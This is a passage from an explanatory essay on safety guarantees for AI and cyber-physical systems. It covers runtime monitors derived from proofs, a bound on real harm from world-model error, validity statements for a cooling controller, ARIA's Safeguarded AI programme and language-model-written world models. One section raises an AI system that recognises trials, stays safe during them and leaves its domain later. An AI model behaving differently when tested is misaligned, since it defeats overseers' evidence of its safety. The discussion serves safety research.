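Static proof also covered only part of the program. The tool couldn't check nearly half of the 49 conditions to prove for the main pot component because they depended on values that arrive during operation. Run-time assertions seem well suited to checking those conditions, but the study lists an assertion as evidence for only one property.

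Khedr and colleagues tested their models in simulation, not on real pots, and did not verify the combined system. They warn that small errors in separate twins may grow when the pots share water. For example, if each of 20 twins underestimates its pot's need by 0.1 litres, a shared plan could be 2 litres short. Each pot's controller keeps final control of the pump and accepts recommendations only while the moisture is in a safe zone, which limits the harm an invalid twin can do.

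### ModelPlex and monitors derived from a proof

Proof and monitoring can also work together. Engineers can prove that a controller is safe in a model, but the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). ModelPlex derives a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to systems with inaccurate sensors and actuators.

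The safety proof establishes a statement of the form

A → [α*]S.

Here A is the set of starting assumptions, α is one cycle of control and physical movement, the star means any number of cycles, and S is the safety condition. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the system starts as assumed, every run of the model is safe.

The monitor compares two successive measurements and checks a different kind of statement:

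⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x).

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run", and x⁺ is the new measurement. The monitor passes if some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. For example, suppose a quantity x in the model grows at the rate x² + x. A reading of 2 followed by one of 3 passes, but 2 followed by 1.9 fails because x can't decrease from 2.

The model can allow many paths, and this test checks whether the system follows one of them, whereas a validation metric measures distance from a single predicted path. A model that allows more behaviour will cause fewer alarms, but it is harder to prove safe because the proof has to cover all of that behaviour.

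The system is guaranteed to be safe now if it started in a state covered by the proof and every transition has passed the monitor. It will remain safe for as long as it behaves as the model allows, but the guarantee does not ensure that the next transition will do so.

### Leaving enough time to act

A monitor on a physical system has to detect trouble before the safety condition fails, because a failure such as a collision can't be reversed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 0.3 metres from it. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to trigger braking at a gap of 42.3 metres. If it waited until the gap was 0.3 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at almost full speed.

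A ModelPlex monitor can check a control decision before it reaches the brakes, so the software can replace an unsafe decision with a fallback. Recovery is harder when the physics differs from the model, because the monitor can detect the difference only from its effects.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared. The decision to brake at 42.3 metres passes the monitor because it is safe in the model. The monitor can detect the weak braking only once the car is slowing down, and by then the car can't stop in time. It hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, however quickly the alarm sounds.

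Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback keeps the system safe after such a violation if it takes effect where the violation began and the system then follows the model's physics. On the wet road, the second condition fails. The engineer could avoid this by verifying a model that allows any deceleration between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. The car would then have to start braking at 52.3 metres. Mitsch and Platzer similarly handle imperfect actuators by letting the physical effect differ from the command by up to a fixed amount.

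### When the measurement itself is wrong

Sensor error weakens a monitor because the monitor compares measurements, not true values. If each position reading can be wrong by up to 1 centimetre and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the calculated speed can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second. The monitor has to accept differences of that size or it will raise false alarms.

Mitsch and Platzer include sensor error in the verified model, so the guarantee can apply to the true state as long as the real errors stay within the modelled limits. Some important quantities can't be measured, so the monitor has to estimate them from how other measurements change over time.

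*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone whose measurements were less accurate than its designers assumed. The drone was meant to follow the walls of an apartment at a distance of at least 200 millimetres, but it repeatedly hit them. In one case, its localisation system reported 210 millimetres when the true distance was 190. The controller continued on its course because the reported distance satisfied the limit.

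The reported distance would have passed a range check. It might also have passed a discrepancy check, because a twin that predicted 210 millimetres would have matched the measurement exactly. The developers found no fault in the software, which handled the number it received as designed.

Di Placido and colleagues suggest adding an uncertainty interval and keeping the drone further away when the localisation error grows. If the error is at most 20 millimetres, a reported distance of at least 220 millimetres ensures that the drone is at least the required 200 away. But a fixed margin based on that one reading would not have prevented the collisions. The reported distance stayed at 200 millimetres while the true distance shrank until the drone hit the wall, so the error must have grown far beyond 20 millimetres.

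The drone therefore needs a way to detect when its localisation is getting worse. The localisation system's own output may not show this, but a separate range sensor pointed at the wall could. If the sensor read 190 millimetres while the localisation system reported 210, the drone could move away from the wall without first determining which reading was wrong.

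## What a safety guarantee inherits from its world model

The proof behind a ModelPlex monitor covers a car only while the car behaves as its model allows. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs for far more general AI systems, which would require models of much more of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches to AI safety under the name guaranteed-safe AI. Each has three components. The *world model* mathematically describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* mathematically describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing how far the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model.

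One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. If that model classifies a dangerous sequence as harmless, the system may accept the order even though the proof contains no mistake.

### What the framework requires of the world model

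Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate those effects by allowing outcomes beyond those that can really occur. A proof that holds for all the allowed outcomes also holds for the real ones, as with the braking model that allowed a range of decelerations.

The world model doesn't have to describe everything. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use, much as an experimental frame determines which model is suitable. A more abstract model can make verification easier but its predictions less accurate. The paper also requires developers to represent each part's domain of applicability, because the part's assumptions may hold only some of the time.

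Ways of building a world model are ranked from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Trained black-box simulators are at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws are at level 4. Some questions would still require measurement even with a perfect model of physics. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

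One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply seems the weakest, because an AI system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover all the ways things could go wrong.

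### From a proof to a bound on real harm

Consider a robot that carries boxes through a warehouse and must not hit anyone. Its world model is meant for dry floors and aisles with at most five people. Four quantities determine what a proof about this model implies for a real trip:

- **ε** is the proven limit on the probability, in the model, that the robot hits someone before leaving the domain.
- **δ** is the largest difference, in total variation, between the model's probabilities for the next step and the real ones while the robot is in the domain.
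- **H** is the number of steps in a trip.
- **η** is the real probability that a trip leaves the domain, for example because someone spills a drink on the floor.

The *total variation* between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the model gives a box a 1 percent chance of slipping and the real chance is 3 percent, the total variation is at least 0.02.

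The bound on real harm takes four steps to derive.

1. Start a model run and a real trip in the same state. It is mathematically possible to pair them so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Repeat this for H steps. The two still match at the end with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ, so the probability that they have separated is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ. This is never more than Hδ.
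3. If the real robot hits someone inside the domain, either the matching model run also contains a collision, which has probability at most ε, or the two runs have separated. The probability of a real collision inside the domain is therefore at most ε + Hδ.
4. The proof does not cover anything that happens after the robot leaves the domain, so count every exit as harm. This adds η.

The result is

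real probability of harm ≤ ε + Hδ + η.

The expression in step 2 comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, where Lobel and Parr (2024) prove it using the overlap between the model's probabilities and the real ones. They also show that errors can accumulate this fast. In their example, a state lasts forever in one world but ends with probability δ at each step in the other. For the robot, this corresponds to a model that omits a hazard with probability δ at every step. Better mathematics can't remove this term, so reducing it takes a better model or a shorter trip.

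Treating exits from the domain separately also has a precedent. The proof in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)* (2021) separates runs that include a very unlikely transition from those that don't, and bounds the probability of the first group. In a simpler calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, the specification holds over H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. That calculation has no term for leaving the domain, so δ would have to cover exits too.

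### Why the proven figure hardly matters

Suppose δ is 0.00001, η is 0.02, and the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the world model is at most one in a million for a trip of 1,000 steps. The bound on the probability of real harm is then about 3 percent, or 30,000 times the proven figure.

| Case | ε | Hδ | η | Bound on real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.030001 |
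| Proof of zero harm in the model | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Proof 100 times weaker | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0301 |
| Model error 10 times smaller | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021001 |
| Exits 200 times rarer | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.010101 |
| Smaller model error and rarer exits | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001101 |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be much lower because many exits are harmless, such as a sixth person walking into the aisle. If a backup system stops the robot safely after 99 percent of exits, the last term falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the 99 percent needs its own evidence. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a smaller core specification outside the modelled scenarios, with a backup system whose world model makes weaker assumptions.

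The bound becomes useless over long periods. At 100,000 steps, Hδ is 1, and even the exact expression allows a 63 percent chance that the model and the real trip have separated. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The benefit comes from the checks between trips, which can stop the robot if conditions have changed. Shorter trips alone don't reduce the total allowance for model error, because ten trips of 100 steps have the same combined allowance as one trip of 1,000.

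### Why δ and η need real-world evidence

A verifier can establish ε by mathematics alone. The other two terms concern how the real world behaves, so someone has to measure them or infer them from other evidence.

If n independent trips include no exits, η is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The 59-run rule for reactor codes uses the same arithmetic. Establishing a limit of 0.02 requires 149 trips without an exit, and a limit of 0.0001 requires about 30,000. A single exit among those 30,000 trips would raise the limit to about 0.00016. The tested trips also have to resemble later ones, so a quiet month of testing is weak evidence about the busiest week of the year.

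Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay where its theories are accurate. The verifier can then bound the probability, under the model, that the system leaves that region. For the robot, this could work for crowding if the model accurately predicts how people move, but not for spilled drinks if the model has no variable for them.

Measuring δ is harder, because it has to cover every state, action and event in the domain. Suppose the model omits the chance that a box falls off a shelf. Bounding the probability of a fall at 0.00001 per step takes about 300,000 independent steps without one. Even then, the result is an average over the conditions tested, and falls could be far more common in one aisle. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a related bound that uses the average error over the states and actions that a *policy*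 (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) visits in the model. This average is easier to estimate, but it applies only to that policy.

Total variation also does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the model predicts that the robot will stop after exactly 2.000 metres and it always stops after 2.001, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value. An engineer might consider an error of 1 millimetre negligible, but it affects the bound as much as any larger error would. One solution is for the model to allow a range of stopping distances.

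### One model, a set of models or a distribution

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose there are two candidate models of the warehouse. The robot never hits anyone in model A but hits someone on half of its trips in model B. Given the evidence, A has a probability of 99.9 percent and B has a probability of 0.1 percent.

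| Approach | Probability of harm the verifier reports | What the guarantee still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone, with a domain | 0 | A's error inside the domain is at most δ, and exits are rare |
| The set of A and B | Up to 0.5 | The set contains the truth, or a model at least as pessimistic |
| A distribution over A and B | 0.0005 | The candidates include a good enough model, and their probabilities are right |

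A set is useful when nobody can predict exactly what will happen but there are reliable limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour. The robot's model could assume that people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the verifier would have to prove safety for every path within that limit. If the set always contains the real probabilities inside the domain, the Hδ term is unnecessary. But a child running at 3 metres per second is outside the set, and widening it to include the child could make the robot so cautious that it never finishes a trip.

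A distribution lets the verifier give unlikely models less weight, so one very pessimistic candidate doesn't rule out every useful action. But the weights may be wrong. If model B is right on 1 percent of trips instead of 0.1 percent, the real probability of harm is 0.005, ten times the reported figure. The paper says that calculating the weights exactly is usually impractical, but predicts that approximations will improve with more computing. But more computing can't add a missing candidate, and data from dry floors may not show which candidate is right on wet ones. Discrepancy terms have the same weakness far from the data.

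It seems best to use sets for quantities with physical limits and distributions for quantities whose frequencies someone has measured. Both approaches need a declared domain of validity, because neither can cover a hazard that every candidate model omits.

### What is known about how model error affects decisions

Many model errors make no difference to what the AI system does, but the three-term bound assumes that every error could lead to harm. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant part of a decision, such as which plan looks safest. This definition resembles Biglari and Denil's criterion, under which a simple model is acceptable wherever it leads to the same decision as a detailed one.

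Average accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. The survey cites research on "objective mismatch", which found that a model's one-step prediction accuracy need not correlate with how well a system using it controls its environment. Planning can make the problem worse because, like an automated design search, it favours options that look good only because the model is wrong.

For example, suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a 1 percent chance of harm. The model is right about 990 of them but wrongly predicts no harm for the other 10. A plan chosen at random has only a 1 percent chance of being one of those 10, but a planner that minimises predicted harm will always choose one. A verifier that rejects any plan with a predicted chance of harm above one in a million doesn't help, because the 10 misjudged plans are the only ones it accepts. The model's average error over all plans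 is 0.0001, but its error for the chosen plan is 0.01.

A model's uncertainty estimates can help a planner avoid such plans, but only if the estimates are reliable. Wang and colleagues report that in research on COMBO, a method for learning from recorded data, unreliable uncertainty estimates sometimes impaired performance. Good calibration on average is not enough, because the planner may select the plans on which the model is most overconfident.

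The survey found many studies that show errors in predictions or plans, but fewer that trace those errors through to actions and their consequences. When a real robot fails, researchers often lack the records to tell whether the cause was the world model, the specification, the timing or the controller. No evaluation resource in the survey measures all five of the following: the validity of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention, and whether safety survives repeated updates. There is therefore little evidence for replacing δ with a smaller figure that counts only the errors that matter for safety.

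### How the AI system's own actions affect η

The probability of leaving the domain depends on the policy under test. If one version of the robot stays in the main aisles and another saves time by crossing the loading bay, where the floor is often wet, the first version's 30,000 trips are not evidence of how often the second will leave the domain. Retraining the robot can cause the same problem, even if the warehouse and the world model stay the same.

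An AI system can also change how other people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. A million miles of safe driving might then no longer be good evidence about the next million. They expect powerful AI systems to create unprecedented situations and recommend assuming that conditions will shift.

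Taking the value of η from trials weakens one argument for guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model partly because tests have difficulty ruling out a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. But such a system could also recognise the trials, stay inside the domain during them and leave it later.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by restricting what any policy can do. A locked gate could keep the robot out of the loading bay under any policy, and a speed limiter could keep it within the tested speeds. Engineers could then check for those two kinds of exit by testing the gate and the limiter, instead of repeating thousands of trips for each new policy. Checking for other exits, such as a spill in the main aisle, would still require trips with the policy the operator intends to use.

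## Writing a checkable validity statement for an AI world model

The bound on real harm in the warehouse example depends on how accurate the world model is inside its domain and how often the robot leaves that domain. Nobody can estimate either until the domain is written down. If an AI system acts without waiting for human approval, software must also be able to check the written conditions while the system runs.

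### A cooling loop with a heat-transfer formula

Suppose an AI controller manages the cooling water in a data centre. The processors sit on a copper plate, and water flows through a smooth pipe, 10 millimetres wide and 1 metre long, inside the plate. The controller adjusts the pump to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the plate below 50 degrees Celsius. The controller's world model uses the Dittus-Boelter formula to predict the plate's temperature. This example and its limits are invented.

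Lowering the flow saves electricity, so the controller will tend to choose the low flows at which Dittus-Boelter overestimates heat transfer. Setting a minimum Reynolds number of 6,000 limits the problem, because at that value Dittus-Boelter gives a heat transfer coefficient only about 8 percent higher than Gnielinski's formula does.

At that limit, with water at about 25 degrees and processors producing 800 watts, the formula predicts that the plate will be 8.5 degrees warmer than the water. If it overestimates heat transfer by 25 percent, the real difference is 10.6 degrees and the prediction is 2.1 degrees too low. A tolerance of 3 degrees leaves 0.9 degrees for other errors.

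The Reynolds number depends on temperature as well as flow, because cold water is more viscous. A flow of 2.5 litres per minute gives a Reynolds number of about 6,600 at 30 degrees but only 5,000 at 18 degrees. Separate limits on flow and temperature would have to reject this flow at 30 degrees or accept it at 18 degrees, so the statement needs a joint limit on both.

### The complete statement

| Field | Entry for the cooling loop | What software can check |
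|---|---|---|
| Property of interest | Highest temperature of the copper plate, in °C | The model has an output with this name and unit |
| Variables | Flow (litres per minute), water temperature at the inlet (°C), processor heat (watts) | Types and units match, and each variable has a sensor |
| Joint region | Flow 2 to 6, inlet 18 to 30, heat 0 to 800, calculated Reynolds number at least 6,000, plate at most 43 °C at the start | Every reading and every planned step meets all the limits together |
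| Time horizon | 10 minutes | No plan relies on a later prediction |
| Error measure and tolerance | Real minus predicted plate temperature, at most 3 °C either way | Plans keep the predicted temperature at or below 43 °C, which leaves room for the error |
| Evidence | 3,000 ten-minute periods picked at random from a year of supervised operation, all with measured errors within 2.5 °C | The files are unchanged, the periods lie inside the region, and the errors are calculated correctly |
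| Monitor | Every second, check the region and compare the plate sensor (accurate to 0.5 °C) with the earlier prediction; a difference above 2.5 °C counts as an exit | The monitor runs on time |
| Response on exit | Full flow, with an ordinary thermostat in control; cut processor power if the plate reads 47 °C | The commands go out within 1 second |
| Version and expiry | World model 1.4, controller 2.0; expires after 12 months or on any change to the model, controller, pipe, coolant or sensors | Version numbers and dates, but physical changes only if someone records them |
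| Remaining condition | No cause outside the listed variables pushes the error above 3 °C | Nothing in advance |

The temperature limits have to allow for prediction error, sensor error and the delay in cutting the power. A plate predicted to reach 43 degrees could actually reach 46, and the sensor could show 46.5, which is still below the 47 that cuts the power. If the pump stops, a 2-kilogram copper plate taking in 800 watts warms by about 1 degree per second. The plate could be at 47.5 degrees just before the sensor reads 47. It would then warm to about 49.6 during the second until the next check and the second it takes to cut the power.

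The evidence field needs more data than the 59-run rule from reactor codes requires. That rule would still allow 5 percent of periods to be out of tolerance, or about seven of the 144 in a day. If 3,000 periods are all within tolerance, the limit falls to about one bad period a week. The periods come from the controller's own operation because conditions picked evenly across the region might include few of the low flows that the controller tends to choose.

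Existing formats can hold parts of such a statement. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether AI agents follow rules when they use software tools, has a small language for world models. A model in this language consists of typed variables and conditions that must hold before and after each action. Software could use such conditions to check that a pump command keeps the Reynolds number above 6,000. The language's types include whole numbers, real numbers and text, but not physical units, so a flow in litres per second would pass as one in litres per minute.

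### Three kinds of condition

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formal rule for when a proof about a model applies to a real system:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the material used to build and check it (such as test data), w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee Ĝ and the assumptions A hold, the real system satisfies the guarantee G. Anything the proof does not establish about the real system therefore has to be in A.

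Engineers can prove some conditions in a validity statement before deployment because those conditions are about software. For the cooling loop, they could prove that the controller never plans beyond 10 minutes and never requests a flow whose calculated Reynolds number is below 6,000.

Other conditions can be observed only during operation, such as the inlet temperature and the error of the last prediction. A check can be no more reliable than its sensor, and confidence that all the conditions hold is lower than confidence in any one of them. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) addresses how to combine confidence from monitors of separate assumptions. If each of four monitored conditions has a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is at least 96 percent, however their failures are related.

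The remaining condition in the table can't be proved or observed in advance. If a technician adds antifreeze that doubles the water's viscosity, the sensors still show the same flow and temperature. The monitor therefore calculates a Reynolds number of 8,000 when the real one is about 4,000, and the region check passes.

The comparison with the plate sensor may pass too. At 200 watts and a calculated Reynolds number of 8,000, the model predicts a plate 1.7 degrees warmer than the water. If the antifreeze halves the heat transfer, the real difference is 3.4 degrees, and the error of 1.7 degrees is below the monitor's limit. At 800 watts the error is 6.7 degrees. The fault could therefore go unnoticed over a weekend of low load and appear when the load rises on Monday.

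A sensor for coolant composition would make this condition observable, but it wouldn't detect limescale, a trapped air bubble or a cause that nobody has thought of. Adding sensors shortens the list of possible surprises but can't show that the list is complete.

Engineers should still write the remaining condition so that an event could prove it wrong. Li and colleagues left out assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would clearly violate them. "No other cause pushes the error above 3 degrees" is better, because a single larger error from another cause would refute it and show that the statement has to change.

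Published guarantees often omit conditions that matter. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. Of the subject labels they gave these assumptions, 54 percent concerned modelling and 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states, which is why the cooling loop's region includes the plate's starting temperature. The survey covers only papers, so engineers may check more than they publish.

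### When the world model keeps learning

A validity statement with a fixed version and expiry date suits a world model that stays the same. But an AI system that learns during operation changes its model continually, and may start using parts of its environment it used to avoid.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a world model that carries a measured estimate of its *abstraction error*, the difference between its simplified behaviour and the environment's. The system would update this estimate as it collected data, and a verifier would use it to decide how far ahead the system may plan. In one example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a main corridor finds a shortcut. Because the model has no data on the forklifts there, it predicts that the shortcut is safe, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

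This would make the joint region and time horizon adjust automatically. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data don't change. Any measured error is also hard to apply to the shortcut, because there are no measurements from it. A simple rule may be safer there, such as treating a route as outside the domain until the robot has crossed it a set number of times under supervision.

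### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort described here to build tools for such statements is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, launched it and is now its technical adviser. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes plans that correspond to several fields in the table:

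- modelling languages that can combine physical dynamics, software, neural networks and different kinds of uncertainty
- versioned storage that records where each model, specification and proof came from
- run-time checks of whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model
- systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole

The storage would accept a theorem only with a proof that software has checked. For the cooling loop, such a proof could guarantee that the predicted temperature stays below 43 degrees, but it would not show that the Dittus-Boelter correlation is accurate in this pipe. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

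The languages are still in development. They are meant partly to over-approximate the behaviour of many domains, according to the list of theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a blog post about the programme, reports that ARIA cut most of the theory teams from the main project. The remaining work covers core software, a general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and example applications. A 300-page account of the theory was due by September 2026.

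Even an ordinary physical model can be awkward to express in this style. CatColab, a modelling tool that Ammann lists as related work, is based on category theory, the mathematics of structures and the relations between them. In *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) explains that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, do not fit the tool's usual approach, and proposes a different approach for them. The cooling loop is one such model.

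ARIA has also shifted its *Safeguarded AI* demonstrations away from physical applications for now and towards cybersecurity, according to the programme page, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. It dropped a planned second funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects will finish. The programme's thesis still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

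### World models written by language models

Writing a world model by hand for every new situation would take too long, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program that calculates the next state from the current state and an action. Their software accepts the program only if it has the right format and runs without breaking *invariants*, rules that must hold in every state. A second language model can also review the program.

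In three small worlds with known rules, programs accepted this way gave exact results in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each step directly made at least one error in every one of its 24 runs. The programs do better because they apply the same rules at every step, so small prediction errors don't build up.

Passing the checks doesn't show that the rules are right. With a weak language model, the software accepted every program, but none reproduced every branch of the rules. Similarly, a cooling-loop program that used the Dittus-Boelter exponent for cooling (0.3) instead of the one for heating (0.4) would understate heat transfer by about 16 percent but still satisfy an invariant such as "the plate is never colder than the water".

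When a program is correct, Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the specification and to *perception*, the step that turns raw observations into values for the model's variables. In the antifreeze example, the error is in the specification, which assumes plain water. If a flow sensor reads 20 percent too high, the error is in perception. The approach applies only where people can write down the rules, and Schwoebel and colleagues leave images and video to learned models.

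In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model that runs properly also represents the right situation. They gave five language models written descriptions of nine simple games, three times each, and compared the 135 resulting world models with versions they had written themselves. A mechanical audit checked, for example, that probabilities added up to 1 and that every action led to a valid state.

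Of the 135 models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 score, a measure of partial agreement, was 0.366. F1 combines the share of the reference that a model reproduces with the share of the model that the reference supports. A model would score 0.33 if it reproduced half the reference and the reference supported a quarter of its structure.

The most common error was adding structure that the reference did not have. In one bidding game, the reference had two bid levels and the instructions prohibited inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 used four and built a model with 101 states. All 27 of its game models passed the audit, but only one matched the reference.

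The scores probably overstate how many of the models would be useless. F1 penalises a model that splits one state into two, even if the split does not change its predictions. The researchers looked only three steps ahead, turned off the language models' extended reasoning for the games, and did not test whether the differences led to worse decisions. Their main conclusion holds despite these limits, because a mechanical audit accepted models that described different games. Software that checks every field of a validity statement for format and consistency could accept a false statement in the same way.

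Another test used 14 social situations, with and without the name of the country. Adding the name changed the structure of the generated models and reduced agreement with the reference for four of the five language models. Results on an automatic checklist of expected content hardly changed. In one workplace case, Llama 3.3 produced a model with 8 states when the country was India and 16 when it was the United States. The researchers generated only one model per case, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

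### Do these statements transfer to open environments?

A sceptic can argue that the cooling loop is easy because engineers had almost everything they needed before AI. Water in a pipe obeys the same laws in every data centre, a few numbers describe its state, and researchers have measured it for a century. Criticality analysts have thousands of benchmark experiments.

An AI system that negotiates contracts or advises the public has nothing comparable. Nobody can list all the variables in advance, since the outcome may depend on a rumour or a law that does not exist yet. People also change their behaviour in response to the system, as drivers may around self-driving cars. Nobody can run a society twice under the same conditions to measure the model's error. A validity statement with a number in every field might do harm, because readers would trust it as much as they trust nuclear statements,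 which are backed by experiments.

The evaluation by Djaffal and colleagues supports part of this argument. They point out that a situation involving several people may have no unique correct model. If so, there is no reference against which to measure structural error. This is less serious for a measurable property, such as how many customers will cancel an order, because two quite different models can both predict it. It is very serious for a property such as "no significant harm to society", which nobody knows how to measure.

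Proponents have three main replies. The first is to choose narrow applications, such as balancing an electricity grid, where the variables are mostly known. This is convincing for those applications, but proponents who make this reply concede the sceptic's point about general-purpose systems.

Another reply is to use conservative models, like the warehouse model that limits only how fast people move. No comparable limit exists for what a person might do after a persuasive conversation, so a conservative model would have to allow every response, which would rule out almost every useful action.

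Proponents also rely on a fallback for when the system leaves its domain. The cooling loop has a good one, which is to switch to full flow and cut the power. A fallback is much less useful when the harm occurs before the monitor reacts, as when an assistant has sent a confidential document to the wrong person.

ARIA's change of direction is not strong evidence for either side. ARIA attributes it to the rapid progress of frontier AI and the lower chance of international agreement on its original plan, not to a failure to model physical systems. But the change means a planned test of the proponents' case in physical settings will not happen soon.

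Software is a favourable environment because people designed its rules and can write them down exactly. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs still rely on assumptions about hardware faults and attackers' abilities, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

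Some uses of an AI world model resemble engineering more than others, so it makes sense to judge each use by whether its variables are known, its tests are repeatable and its fallback is safe.

| Use | Known, measurable variables | Repeatable tests | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling loop | Yes | Yes | Full flow, then a power cut |
| Security-critical software | Yes, except for hardware faults and new attacks | Yes | Often, by stopping or restarting |
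| Electricity grid balancing | Mostly, though demand depends on people | Partly, with past records and simulators | Conventional control, if it can take over in time |
| Medicine supply chain | Stocks and deliveries, but not suppliers' decisions | Few | Human planners, if stocks last long enough |
| Assistant that negotiates or advises the public | No | No | Rarely, once people have acted |

In the middle rows, a validity statement can cover part of the problem. An ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. A validity statement for such a model could cover delivery times under ordinary conditions and specify that human planners take over when a supplier closes.

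For the assistant in the last row, a developer could still prove that the software can't transfer money or send a file without a person's approval. That proof needs a model of the assistant's permissions, which are fixed and testable, but not of how people will respond to what the assistant tells them. It gives no assurance about those responses.
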